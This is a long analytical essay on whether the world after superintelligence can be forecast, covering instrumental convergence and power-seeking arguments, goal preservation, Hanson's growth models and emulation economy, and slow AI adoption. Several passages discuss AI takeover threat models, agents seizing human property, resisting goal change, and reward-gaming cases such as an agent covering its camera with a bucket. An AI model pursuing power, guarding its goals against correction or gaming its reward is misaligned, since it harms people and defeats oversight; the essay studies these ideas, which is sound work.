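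The main weakness of the model is its assumption that desires about different worlds are independent. An agent in the model could love one world and hate another that differed only by a gust of wind. Real goals are more regular. An agent that values a million paperclips will probably value a million and one slightly more, so it will keep having a use for wire. One critic told Gallow it seemed clear that the vast majority of random goals would favour control over the future, and Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about that. The model seems a fair test of what follows from knowing nothing about an agent's desires, but it is a poor description of any agent trained for a purpose.

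Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. His agents face a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes, and they choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Write L(t) for the set of gambles over outcomes that an agent could still choose from on reaching point t in the tree. The value of being at t is then

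u(t) = the largest expected utility of any gamble in L(t).

It follows that if L(t) contains everything in L(t′) and more, t is at least as good as t′ whatever the agent wants, because adding options can't make the best one worse. This need not hold for Gallow's agents, because they may care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. An agent that hates taking time off from calculating pi might refuse to conquer the world even if conquest left it free to calculate forever. Tarsney's trees leave out such preferences unless the list of outcomes includes them.

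Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that it may not predict much. An agent must often choose between different kinds of power, where neither option includes everything the other does. For example, an agent that could control either a country's power stations or its chip factories would have to choose based on its final goals, so a forecaster who didn't know those goals couldn't predict the choice. Prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would make almost any goal easier to achieve. The convergence forecast is therefore strongest for a single machine that could take everything, and considerably weaker for one with many rivals of similar strength.

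Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that even this is far from showing that catastrophe would follow. Even if power would help many agents, they might not pursue it, and those that did might not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who themselves use a convergence argument, similarly concede that a nation-state may seek power without obliterating its competitors if it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

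Whether modest weight is enough depends on what else the agent wants. Suppose a machine values human freedom at 1,000 units and each star system full of cheesecakes at one unit. It would leave people free if that meant giving up fewer than 1,000 star systems, but not if it meant giving up a million. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", and he doesn't think anyone has shown that it is likely. A machine that wants a quart of milk instead can't be swamped in this way, however capable it is. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether advanced machines would have goals they could always advance further with more resources.

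Thorstad considers the best-known evidence that training gives machines goals nobody intended. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They trained another to open chests with keys, and it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand much more about what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence charged with curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This last piece of evidence is weak, because a chatbot's answers in conversation may differ from what a more capable agent would do. Thorstad also notes that a system that aimed to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them. But he is right that the catastrophic forecast needs a premise about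 how little the machine cares about people. That premise is a claim about the machine's final goals, and the convergence argument was supposed to work without one.

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on raising the probability that an agent achieves its goal and accounts based on fit, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

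### Whether the goals would last

Predicting the world from an agent's goals also requires that the agent keep them. Gallow found that keeping one's desires was the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. She doesn't press it, so she paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. They argue that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

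A critic replying to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argued that the mistake happens on the first day, when Marian still wants a blue wall and knowingly chooses something that will prevent it. Another critic put the disagreement in symbols. Let V₀ be how an agent values the world now, Vₜ how it will value the world at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) judges the whole future by its present goals, so it resists changing them, whereas an agent that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) would, if it could, immediately give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

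Southan answered that the paper denies only that instrumental rationality by itself requires agents to keep their goals. He found it plausible that people would build machines that protect their goals for other reasons. The critics seem right about agents that judge the future by their present goals, and both sides can accept that not every agent must work this way. A forecaster would therefore need to know both the particular machine's current goals and how it treats its own future goals.

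### Bostrom's track hypothesis

In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, Bostrom proposed finding out what a superintelligence would want by looking at the people who build it. Unless they make a serious mistake, he reasoned, it will have the values they give it and will not change its most fundamental ones. Its technology will let it arrange the world to suit those values. Only a fairly small number of values are likely to be common among the most influential people when it is built. Each of these values defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value favours. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because once events were on a track towards one of these attractors, they would inexorably reach it.

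If the builders valued only pleasure, for example, the forecast would be that matter gradually comes to form whatever structures produce the most pleasure. Bostrom admitted that those structures might be hard to compute. Similarly, someone who knows that the chess program Stockfish aims for checkmate can't predict from that alone where the pieces will stand at the end of the game.

The hypothesis works best if one superintelligence gets far ahead. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent competitors. If there were, perhaps none would reach its preferred state, though he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. The hypothesis also treats values as quantities to maximise, but many people would rather have rules that let others keep making their own choices. If the builders felt that way, we could use their values to predict something about the laws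 of the future world, but much less about what its inhabitants would do with their freedom.

The most doubtful step is the transfer of values from people to the machine. Yudkowsky thinks it possible "in principle and in difficult practice", but argues that human values contain too much information for a simple instruction such as "make humans happy" to capture. Thorstad's evidence that language models grasp moral reasons only partly helps with this problem, because by the orthogonality thesis a machine could understand what people value without sharing it. A forecaster who expected the transfer to fail would have to rely on convergence and on whatever the training suggested about the machine's goal. The behaviour of the agent with the bucket, for example, makes sense given that its reward depended on visibly dry tomatoes.

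If the transfer succeeds, however, human dispositions would again help predict what happens. The treatment of shareholders, for example, would depend on what the builders wanted. A company founder who set the goals alone might protect existing property and favour his own children. A government that had taken over the project might cancel the founder's shares. To judge which is more likely, we would have to study ambition, loyalty, family feeling and the politics of whoever was in charge, which is the sort of evidence this view initially set aside.

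The evidence would be harder to use than in ordinary forecasting, though. Most of what we know about human behaviour concerns averages over many people. A demographer can estimate how many parents in a large country will leave money to their children, but can say little about what five particular people would do with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky also discusses giving a machine an idealised version of human preferences, such as what people would want if they knew everything relevant and had thought it through. Today's behaviour would be only indirect evidence of those preferences, since people who knew much more might want quite different things.

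Human dispositions also affect whether the transfer succeeds. In the kind of race Vinge imagined, a team may skip the tests that would have revealed a mistaken goal, so we can partly predict the chance of failure from human motives. But after such a failure, those motives would help us very little in predicting what the machine did next, unless it had picked up human tendencies from its training.

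## The view that economics and human nature still apply

Robin Hanson, the economist who told Vinge that our view of the future fades gradually rather than stopping at a fixed point, has made the fullest attempt to forecast through the transition with ordinary social science. He argues from economic history that growth could soon jump to a much higher rate. He also uses mostly economics to predict what the world would be like if the machines behind the jump were copies of human minds. The two arguments rely on quite different regularities, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

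### Jumps in the growth rate

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked for a simple pattern in world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so he used figures that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population estimates, and replaced the oldest with newer estimates. Three periods of steady growth, which Hanson called hunting, farming and industry, fit these figures well. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry.

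The industrial figure looks wrong, because the actual world economy was doubling about every 15 years. It comes from the way Hanson joined the periods together. He combined the output x of an old way of growing with the output y of a new one as

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where a controls how abruptly the new one takes over. If a is very large, total output is simply whichever of x and y is bigger, so the growth rate switches almost at once. If a is close to zero, the switch is very slow. The best fit put a at 2.4 for the change to farming and at 0.094 for the change to industry. In this model industry doesn't overtake the older economy until 2020, so a doubling time of 15 years in 2000 meant that the economy was still speeding up towards 6.3.

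Farming therefore grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If another jump of similar size came, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, to between 1.3 weeks (dividing by 246) and 2.3 weeks (dividing by 144). An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

Hanson presented the argument to general readers in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. This time he started from the observed doubling time of 15 years, used rounder jumps of 60- and 250-fold, and concluded that the economy would double every week to every month. His arithmetic is wrong, because 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. So even someone who accepts the whole argument should allow for a doubling time of between a week and three months.

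The evidence is compatible with a much wider range than that. Hanson also tried a model in which four periods of growth add together, and it matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. It implied that the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. He then tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The four-period model forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and the actual figure was 37-fold. The three-period model, which he preferred, forecast only 22-fold growth, although its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed.

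The data are also poor. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* had written a mathematical paper on the subject but still doubted that sophisticated models gave more insight than informal debate.

Bostrom points out that today's normal growth would once have seemed preposterous, and the two past jumps support him. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss another jump merely because nobody has seen growth that fast. But two cases are too few to show how much such jumps vary in size, or whether there will be a third. Hanson adds a case by including the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, but he concedes that this isn't directly comparable with economic output.

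Hanson has stated this conclusion with varying confidence. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely" see such a change within a century. A later version of the passage, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could" instead, and he wrote in the abstract of the December 2000 version that the evidence "weakly suggests" a new period of growth. He also complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the opening of the 2008 article was bolder than his draft, where he had written only that the next economy "may" follow a dramatic break.

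None of this depends on human nature. Hanson treats history as a series of broken trends and extrapolates the pattern of the breaks. A shareholder can't learn from that pattern who would own the new economy. Hanson had to say what the new technology would be before he could answer that.

### Copied people

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers learn to make cheap emulations of human brains, or "ems", before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. He then applies widely accepted results from economics and other sciences to one question after another and tries to fit the answers into a consistent picture. He asks what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, whether or not he would like the result.

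Hanson expects brains to remain so poorly understood that engineers could make only a limited number of useful tweaks to the copies. He therefore keeps the psychology of each mind roughly fixed and changes how quickly workers can be produced and how fast they think. A human lawyer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas an employer could copy a trained em as soon as a suitable computer was free. Ems could also run at different speeds. A typical one would think a thousand times as fast as a human, so it would experience a year in under nine hours.

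These changes in cost can lead to large changes in behaviour. For example, in a passage of the book that Econlib reprints, Hanson suggests that firms now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more. Since anyone could copy a skilled em as easily as an unskilled one, most of the extra pay for skill would disappear, and firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Similarly, people notice a delay in conversation, and an em running a thousand times faster would notice a delay a thousand times shorter. Such ems would need to be within about 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality, so Hanson expects them to crowd into a few dense cities. In both cases the ems want what people want now, but they face different prices and distances.

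Independently of the historical pattern, Hanson expects ems to bring fast growth because factories could make these workers as quickly as they make other equipment. He cites 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. Even if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib (2016). He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that one could have made the same argument against the jumps to farming and industry, which obstacles probably delayed but did not prevent.

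The assumption that emulations come first now looks doubtful. Hanson thought that when emulations arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability. AI has advanced very far since 2016 without anyone copying a human brain. The book may still be useful, depending on how many of its predictions rely on the machines being human.

### How free copying lowers wages

The most important of those predictions is that ems would earn little more than it costs to run them. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, derives this from the choices of a single em, a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to lend the money for a copy, who would have her skills but would have to find a job of her own. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living.

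Let w be the yearly wage of a contract lawyer, c the yearly cost of running a copy, including repayments on the loan, and m the least she would need on top of that for her life to be worth living. She then agrees to a copy whenever

w ≥ c + m.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000, c is $5,000 and m is another $5,000. She would accept any wage above $10,000, so she agrees. The copy competes with other lawyers and lowers the wage slightly. The wage is still far above $10,000, so she and her copy keep agreeing to more copies until it falls to $10,000. If clients spend the same total on contracts as before, there are then ten times as many contract lawyers, most of them copies of her.

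Suppose another em is just as good at the job but has an m of only $1,000. He keeps agreeing to be copied until the wage falls to $6,000. Her copies can no longer earn what they need, so his replace them. The wage therefore ends up at c plus the smallest m among ems who are good enough at the job. Hanson estimates that once engineers had scanned 1,000 competing humans and found 1,000 useful mental tweaks, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em.

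This result holds only if enough ems are willing to make copies, ems do not organise to keep wages up, lenders can collect their loans, and governments fail to restrict copying. Hanson thinks strong worldwide regulation could prevent the fall in wages, but that it would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

The derivation uses human psychology only to say that a few capable people would accept copying on these terms, and it holds even if nearly everyone else would refuse. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Evidence about average behaviour would help very little in predicting who these people would be.

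Hanson's argument therefore allows human nature to change. Each em keeps the values of its original, but the values of the population change as the more willing ems multiply. In 1994 he expected this to happen very fast and to affect some deep attitudes. For example, an employer might want a copy for a risky venture that will probably end in the copy's deletion, which many people would regard as dying. Others might think it not much worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, and Hanson expects copies of these people to dominate the population.

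In a post for Econlib, Caplan almost completely agreed with Hanson that pay for humans and robots alike would fall to subsistence once intelligent machines were cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for workers. Humans could still live well on income from their property. His main objection was about which humans the ems would be copies of.

### Docile slaves or driven professionals

In his review, Caplan asked why most ems wouldn't be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, who work all the time, have hardly any personal life and never complain. Caplan (2016) later explained why he expected a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves with little human personality. He argued that people feel little sympathy for anything they don't consider human, and that neither they nor their courts would consider ems human. At the start, humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the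 copies woke up in, and without moral or legal barriers they would do whatever was most profitable.

According to Caplan, the only self-interested reason not to enslave workers is that an owner doesn't know how much they can do, especially if the owner can choose docile people. With ems, an owner could find out by making a few dozen copies of one, giving them life-or-death incentives to excel, and seeing what they achieved. He could then threaten every other copy with horrible pain unless it achieved as much. Caplan sees little reason for this to change, because treating ems more kindly would cost more as their numbers grew, and docile ems wouldn't rebel. He considers this a very good outcome for humanity because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

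Hanson accepts that owners would want the most productive ems, but he disagrees about which people those would be. He thinks the best guide is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that threats of pain don't motivate them. Such threats seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, his review of the economic literature found that masters often gave slaves with complex jobs more freedom and some income of their own, because those jobs depended more on motivation. Psychologists link passivity, which includes docility, most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. Hanson also pointed out that early scans would destroy the original brain. The first ems would be successful people who had volunteered, and they wouldn't volunteer if they expected to become slaves.

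The fall in wages would also make slavery less profitable. If a free em earns $6,000 a year and costs $5,000 to run, an owner gains at most $1,000 by not paying it. Guarding the em, or a modest loss of motivation, could easily cost more than that. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, raised another difficulty. An owner who checked on typical ems once a day would leave them alone for about three years at a time by the ems' own clock. McCluskey compared this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, where slavery did not work well.

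Caplan's assumption about which people would be copied affects much of the book. He first said that at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong if owners copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan revised his estimate to 80 per cent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages from those pages as misreadings, quibbles about words or points on which Caplan offered no verdict. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, six of them apparently because he assumed that the people copied would be robot-like. He thought, for instance, that ems would form groups only when told to and would never disagree with one another. Five pages are a small sample, and Hanson was assessing criticism of his own book.

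Hanson seems to have the better evidence about complex work, but nearly all of it comes from people who are free to leave. Caplan argued that modern employers avoid inflicting pain because their workers would quit, which an enslaved em couldn't do. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who produced a bomb while fearing execution if they failed. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he also acknowledged that Soviet and Nazi slaves normally had low productivity. Hanson conceded that he couldn't offer much assurance that attitudes towards slavery would stay the same. If the law allowed it, employers could cheaply fill a whole sector with copies of one productive slave. Hanson had described something like Caplan's outcome in 2008, when he wrote that if docile minds proved the most productive, the robot world might consist mainly of trillions of copies of a few very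 docile people.

Both economists assume that human motives stay the same, and they agree that competition would select the most productive ems. They still predict very different societies because they disagree about which minds produce the most under which treatment, and about what the law would permit. Better knowledge of human nature wouldn't settle this. Some people are extremely docile and others extremely driven, and if copying were cheap, copies of either small group could make up nearly the whole population. A forecaster would also need to know how people would be selected for copying.

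### Conflict between generations

In Hanson's scenario, humans would no longer earn much by working, but they would own everything at the start. He expects those who own land, or businesses that build or supply the machines, to grow richer about as fast as the economy grows. They would keep this wealth only if the ems, who would vastly outnumber them and think much faster, continued to respect their claims to it.

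Hanson thinks economics and human nature might still apply, because conflicts of this kind are familiar. Chalmers had worried that superintelligent machines would compete with humans for valuable things, and that they might act on values humans don't share. Hanson's reply, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), treats both as common conflicts between generations. Old people become weaker than the young and could lose everything to them, but in rich countries they mostly live on savings and pensions that younger strangers honour. Values also change between generations, and most of our ancestors from a few centuries ago would probably dislike many of our loyalties.

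He therefore recommends that people prepare for superintelligence by strictly enforcing ordinary contracts about retirement and inheritance. In Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that such contracts would let older generations save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. He also wants humans and machines to keep the peace through the same institutions that they use among themselves. If ems relied on the courts to protect their own savings, they would have a reason not to undermine the courts by robbing humans. In 1994 he compared this to the reason short people don't conspire to kill all tall people, which is that they have tall friends and would have to wonder which group would be next.

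Caplan's answer was about speed. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property. If a hundred generations pass in one human year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

which matches his figure of around 40 per cent a year. A hundred generations may be too many. At a thousand times human speed, a generation of 25 years lasts about nine days, so a human year contains 40 of them, and the chance is 18 per cent. That is still an alarming risk for somebody who hopes to live on dividends for thirty years.

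The calculation also assumes that each generation faces the same, independent risk. The risk could fall if respecting contracts became an entrenched habit, or rise as humans became less important to the ems' economy. But Caplan is right that an arrangement stable enough to last a human lifetime today might last much less human time once ems were in charge. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". He expects the em era to last a year or two in human time, and says he can tell us little about what would happen to humans after that.

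Human generations also share much of their psychology, but AI that doesn't copy a human brain might not share it. Hanson notes that natural selection gave people enough sympathy for their young and elderly relatives to keep the species going, though people have still killed them when food was very short. Ems would inherit that sympathy, but another kind of machine might have nothing like it. The rest of his argument could still apply to such machines, as long as there were many of them and each needed courts and contracts to deal with the others.

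Hanson has since restated his position for AI in general. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he says the next transition will come sometime in the next few centuries if past trends continue. He expects it to take roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. This is slower than the one or two weeks he estimated in his 2000 paper, and it fits the observed doubling time of 15 years better. The critic who quotes him sides with Yudkowsky and says Hanson's arguments did little to reduce his worry about AI.

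### What would carry over to machines unlike people

The wage argument hardly depends on workers having human minds. The only human quantity in it was the contract lawyer's m, which is zero for a machine with no preferences about its standard of living. The machine's owner will build another whenever the extra output covers the cost. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar case about machines with general human-level ability. If they multiply much faster than railways and other equipment, each additional worker has less equipment to work with and adds less to output, so wages fall.

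The effect on human wages is less certain. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson uses a simple growth model to show that machines can raise wages at first, by making the remaining human jobs more valuable, and lower them later by taking over those jobs too. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he allows that some rich people might still pay real humans to serve and entertain them. If so, some human wages could rise, but only because of a human taste that machines might not share.

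Selection would also work on other kinds of minds. In 1994 Hanson argued that the population would come to consist of whichever uploads earned the best long-term return on their investments, including investments in new copies. Uploads that were reluctant to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population, and so would those that made copies they couldn't support. This requires only that minds differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that they must cover their own costs, so it would apply to trading programs as much as to lawyers. But it may tell us little about what the winners would be like. Hanson and Caplan, both economists, expected the most productive minds to win but disagreed about whether those minds would have personalities.

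Other parts of the scenario depend on human psychology. Hanson expects ems to fall in love, gossip, argue and commit crimes, because people have always done these things. He also expects copies of the same person to trust one another more than family members do today, and therefore to borrow money and take part in politics as a group. These predictions would not follow if engineers had designed the new workers from scratch.

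Hanson's early theory of growth suggests that human impatience would matter less after the transition. His 1998 paper, which he summarises in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, explains growth by the supply of and demand for investment. When growth is slow, as it is today, the supply depends on the return people require before they will put off spending. When growth is fast, the limit is how much wealth the world has to invest. If an investment doubled every month, even impatient people would have a strong reason to invest nearly all they had, so a forecaster could predict similar behaviour from very different people.

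All the predictions based on competition assume there are rivals who can't agree to stop competing. If one company, government or machine controlled all the copying, it could decide how many workers there were and what they received, and we would have to know its goals to predict the outcome.

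## The view that people and institutions will set the pace

A fourth group of writers thinks that, however clever a machine is, most of the time between its invention and its effects on the world will be spent waiting for people and institutions to adapt, as when a hospital rewrites its procedures or a workforce learns new software. Hanson's economy of copied workers avoids these delays. If this group is right, ordinary forecasting will not break down, because whatever slowed earlier technologies will slow this one too.

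Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, argued in the 1998 symposium on Vinge's singularity that any singularity stops being one if you add "a simple resistive term", and that there is always such a term. Air resistance, for example, increases with a falling body's speed until the body stops accelerating. Benford meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and power failures would interrupt any group that raced ahead. He also expected that the group would have to defend its physical necessities against "outraged humanity", because "envy is eternal".

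Vinge answered that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't depend much on the people left behind. We also can't tell from a resistive term when growth will slow. Air resistance limits a skydiver's speed, for example, but only at about 200 kilometres an hour.

The philosopher Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" and didn't believe that everything would change within weeks of its arrival. He argued that very fast minds would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people to cooperate. Even a superintelligence would need money to change anything, and it would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations it dealt with. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity noticeably improved.

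More's argument is strongest when there are only a few superintelligences. He thought a handful of them would hardly speed up overall development, but accepted that change could be faster if superintelligence became widespread or if advanced robotics arrived first. Much of the delay he described comes from waiting for humans, but millions of ems would mostly deal with one another.

### AI as normal technology

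In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a much more detailed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products. As adoption spreads, companies may have to reorganise and governments may have to change laws. Each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast, because AI mostly does good or harm when people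 use it.

Safety is one of the limits on how quickly AI is adopted. In earlier work they had listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can go wrong in ways that their developers don't notice. For example, a tool from the health-software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when the company tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly identifying patients who were already being treated for sepsis.

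Developing products can be slow for the same reason. AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: better software allows more driving, which provides data for better software. But that loop took over two decades, because nobody could safely put thousands of unreliable self-driving cars on the road to learn from their crashes.

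The last stage depends on how fast organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electrification of American factories, which took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central generating station to appear in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned the building around the production line, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people.

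Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the picture of intelligence behind Yudkowsky's chess example. Computers dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, and the two think few important tasks are like that. They predict, for instance, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. He objected that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts, so it would be odd if people were already close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had meant people with training, data and computers, whose abilities aren't fixed by biology. The clarification is fair, but it doesn't show that such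 teams are near the limit, and a forecasting tournament would be better evidence than either argument.

Even if this view is right about speed, the social effects of AI remain hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no one's guess about those effects in three to five years is better than anyone else's, even if the technology stops improving. They point to Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the *AI 2027* authors, who in 2021 published a forecast of the years to 2026. Its technical predictions proved very accurate, but he later conceded that its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction. When his group asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025, but declined to describe 2035 or 2045. A shareholder who agrees with them can probably expect courts and companies to survive the next ten years, but won't know which companies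 to own.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

The best running record of adoption comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses with employees every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of them had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that about 10 per cent had by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, so the earlier and later figures can't be compared. On the new question, the share was 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025, 21.8 per cent in late July 2026 and 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. If the share kept rising at that rate, half of American firms would be using AI towards the end of 2029.

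Firms have been good at predicting their own adoption of AI, although only six months ahead. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to be using AI within six months, and a note from the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the mid-year share was in line with those plans. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms were using AI in a survey running from November 2025 to January 2026, and that businesses expected the share to reach 22 per cent within six months. In July it was almost exactly 22 per cent.

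The survey question has been less stable. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence", adding that this was the new name for AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new wording, which gives "virtual SI agents for customer service" as an example. In the next survey, the share of firms answering that they did not know rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, while the share answering yes fell slightly to 24.2 per cent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cautions that nobody has established that the new name caused this. Two weeks later, the share answering yes was back up to 25.0 per cent. But the question has now changed twice in a year for reasons unrelated to how fast firms were adopting AI, and anyone extending the series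 has to account for both changes.

A simple count of firms can also mislead in either direction. It understates how many people work at firms that use AI, because large firms use it more. Weighting firms by employment raised the working paper's figure from 18 to 32 per cent. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's chart shows a rise from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to around 40 per cent in October. The count can also overstate how much firms use AI, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

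Other surveys show an even larger gap between using AI and being changed by it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses and found that 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These businesses had been through Goldman's training programme and aren't typical of small businesses in general.

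Narayanan and Kapoor expected this sort of gap, which they summarise as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day.

These figures are good evidence that AI does not spread through ordinary firms almost as soon as it works, but they are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Firms have been adopting tools that help their employees, and we may not be able to infer much from how fast they do so about machines that could replace the whole firm.

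### Racing and restraint

People might set the pace by deciding to hold the technology back, as well as through adoption. Vinge thought competition would defeat any such attempt, but Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from the history of competition.

They agree that companies often compete by cutting corners on safety, as American steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms did. These firms could leave the costs of accidents to workers or customers, who couldn't easily judge the danger beforehand. They stopped competing this way once regulators made them bear those costs. With self-driving cars, regulators needed to do relatively little. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence, fell behind and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

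They raise social media as a counterexample themselves. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, regardless of the harm to users, and regulators were slow to act. They suggest the difference is that everyone can see whose car has crashed, whereas researchers still dispute what social media does to people. Some uses of AI will resemble cars in this respect, and others will resemble social media.

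Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to countries. A government that lets companies deploy unsafe AI will mostly see the accidents happen at home, so it has little reason to race. They compare this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But their analysis excludes military AI and focuses mainly on races to deploy AI rather than races to develop it. The two nations in Vinge's scenario were racing to develop a military technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor's history doesn't cover the case that worried him most.

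Both forecasts assume business as usual, but they disagree because they draw on different parts of the past. Someone who studies arms races will expect developers to press on, while someone who studies steamboats will expect a regulator to stop them eventually. In September 2026, technology executives signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the Speaker of the House described it as voluntary commitments by the industry. The rules that ended the earlier races went further, because companies had to obey them.

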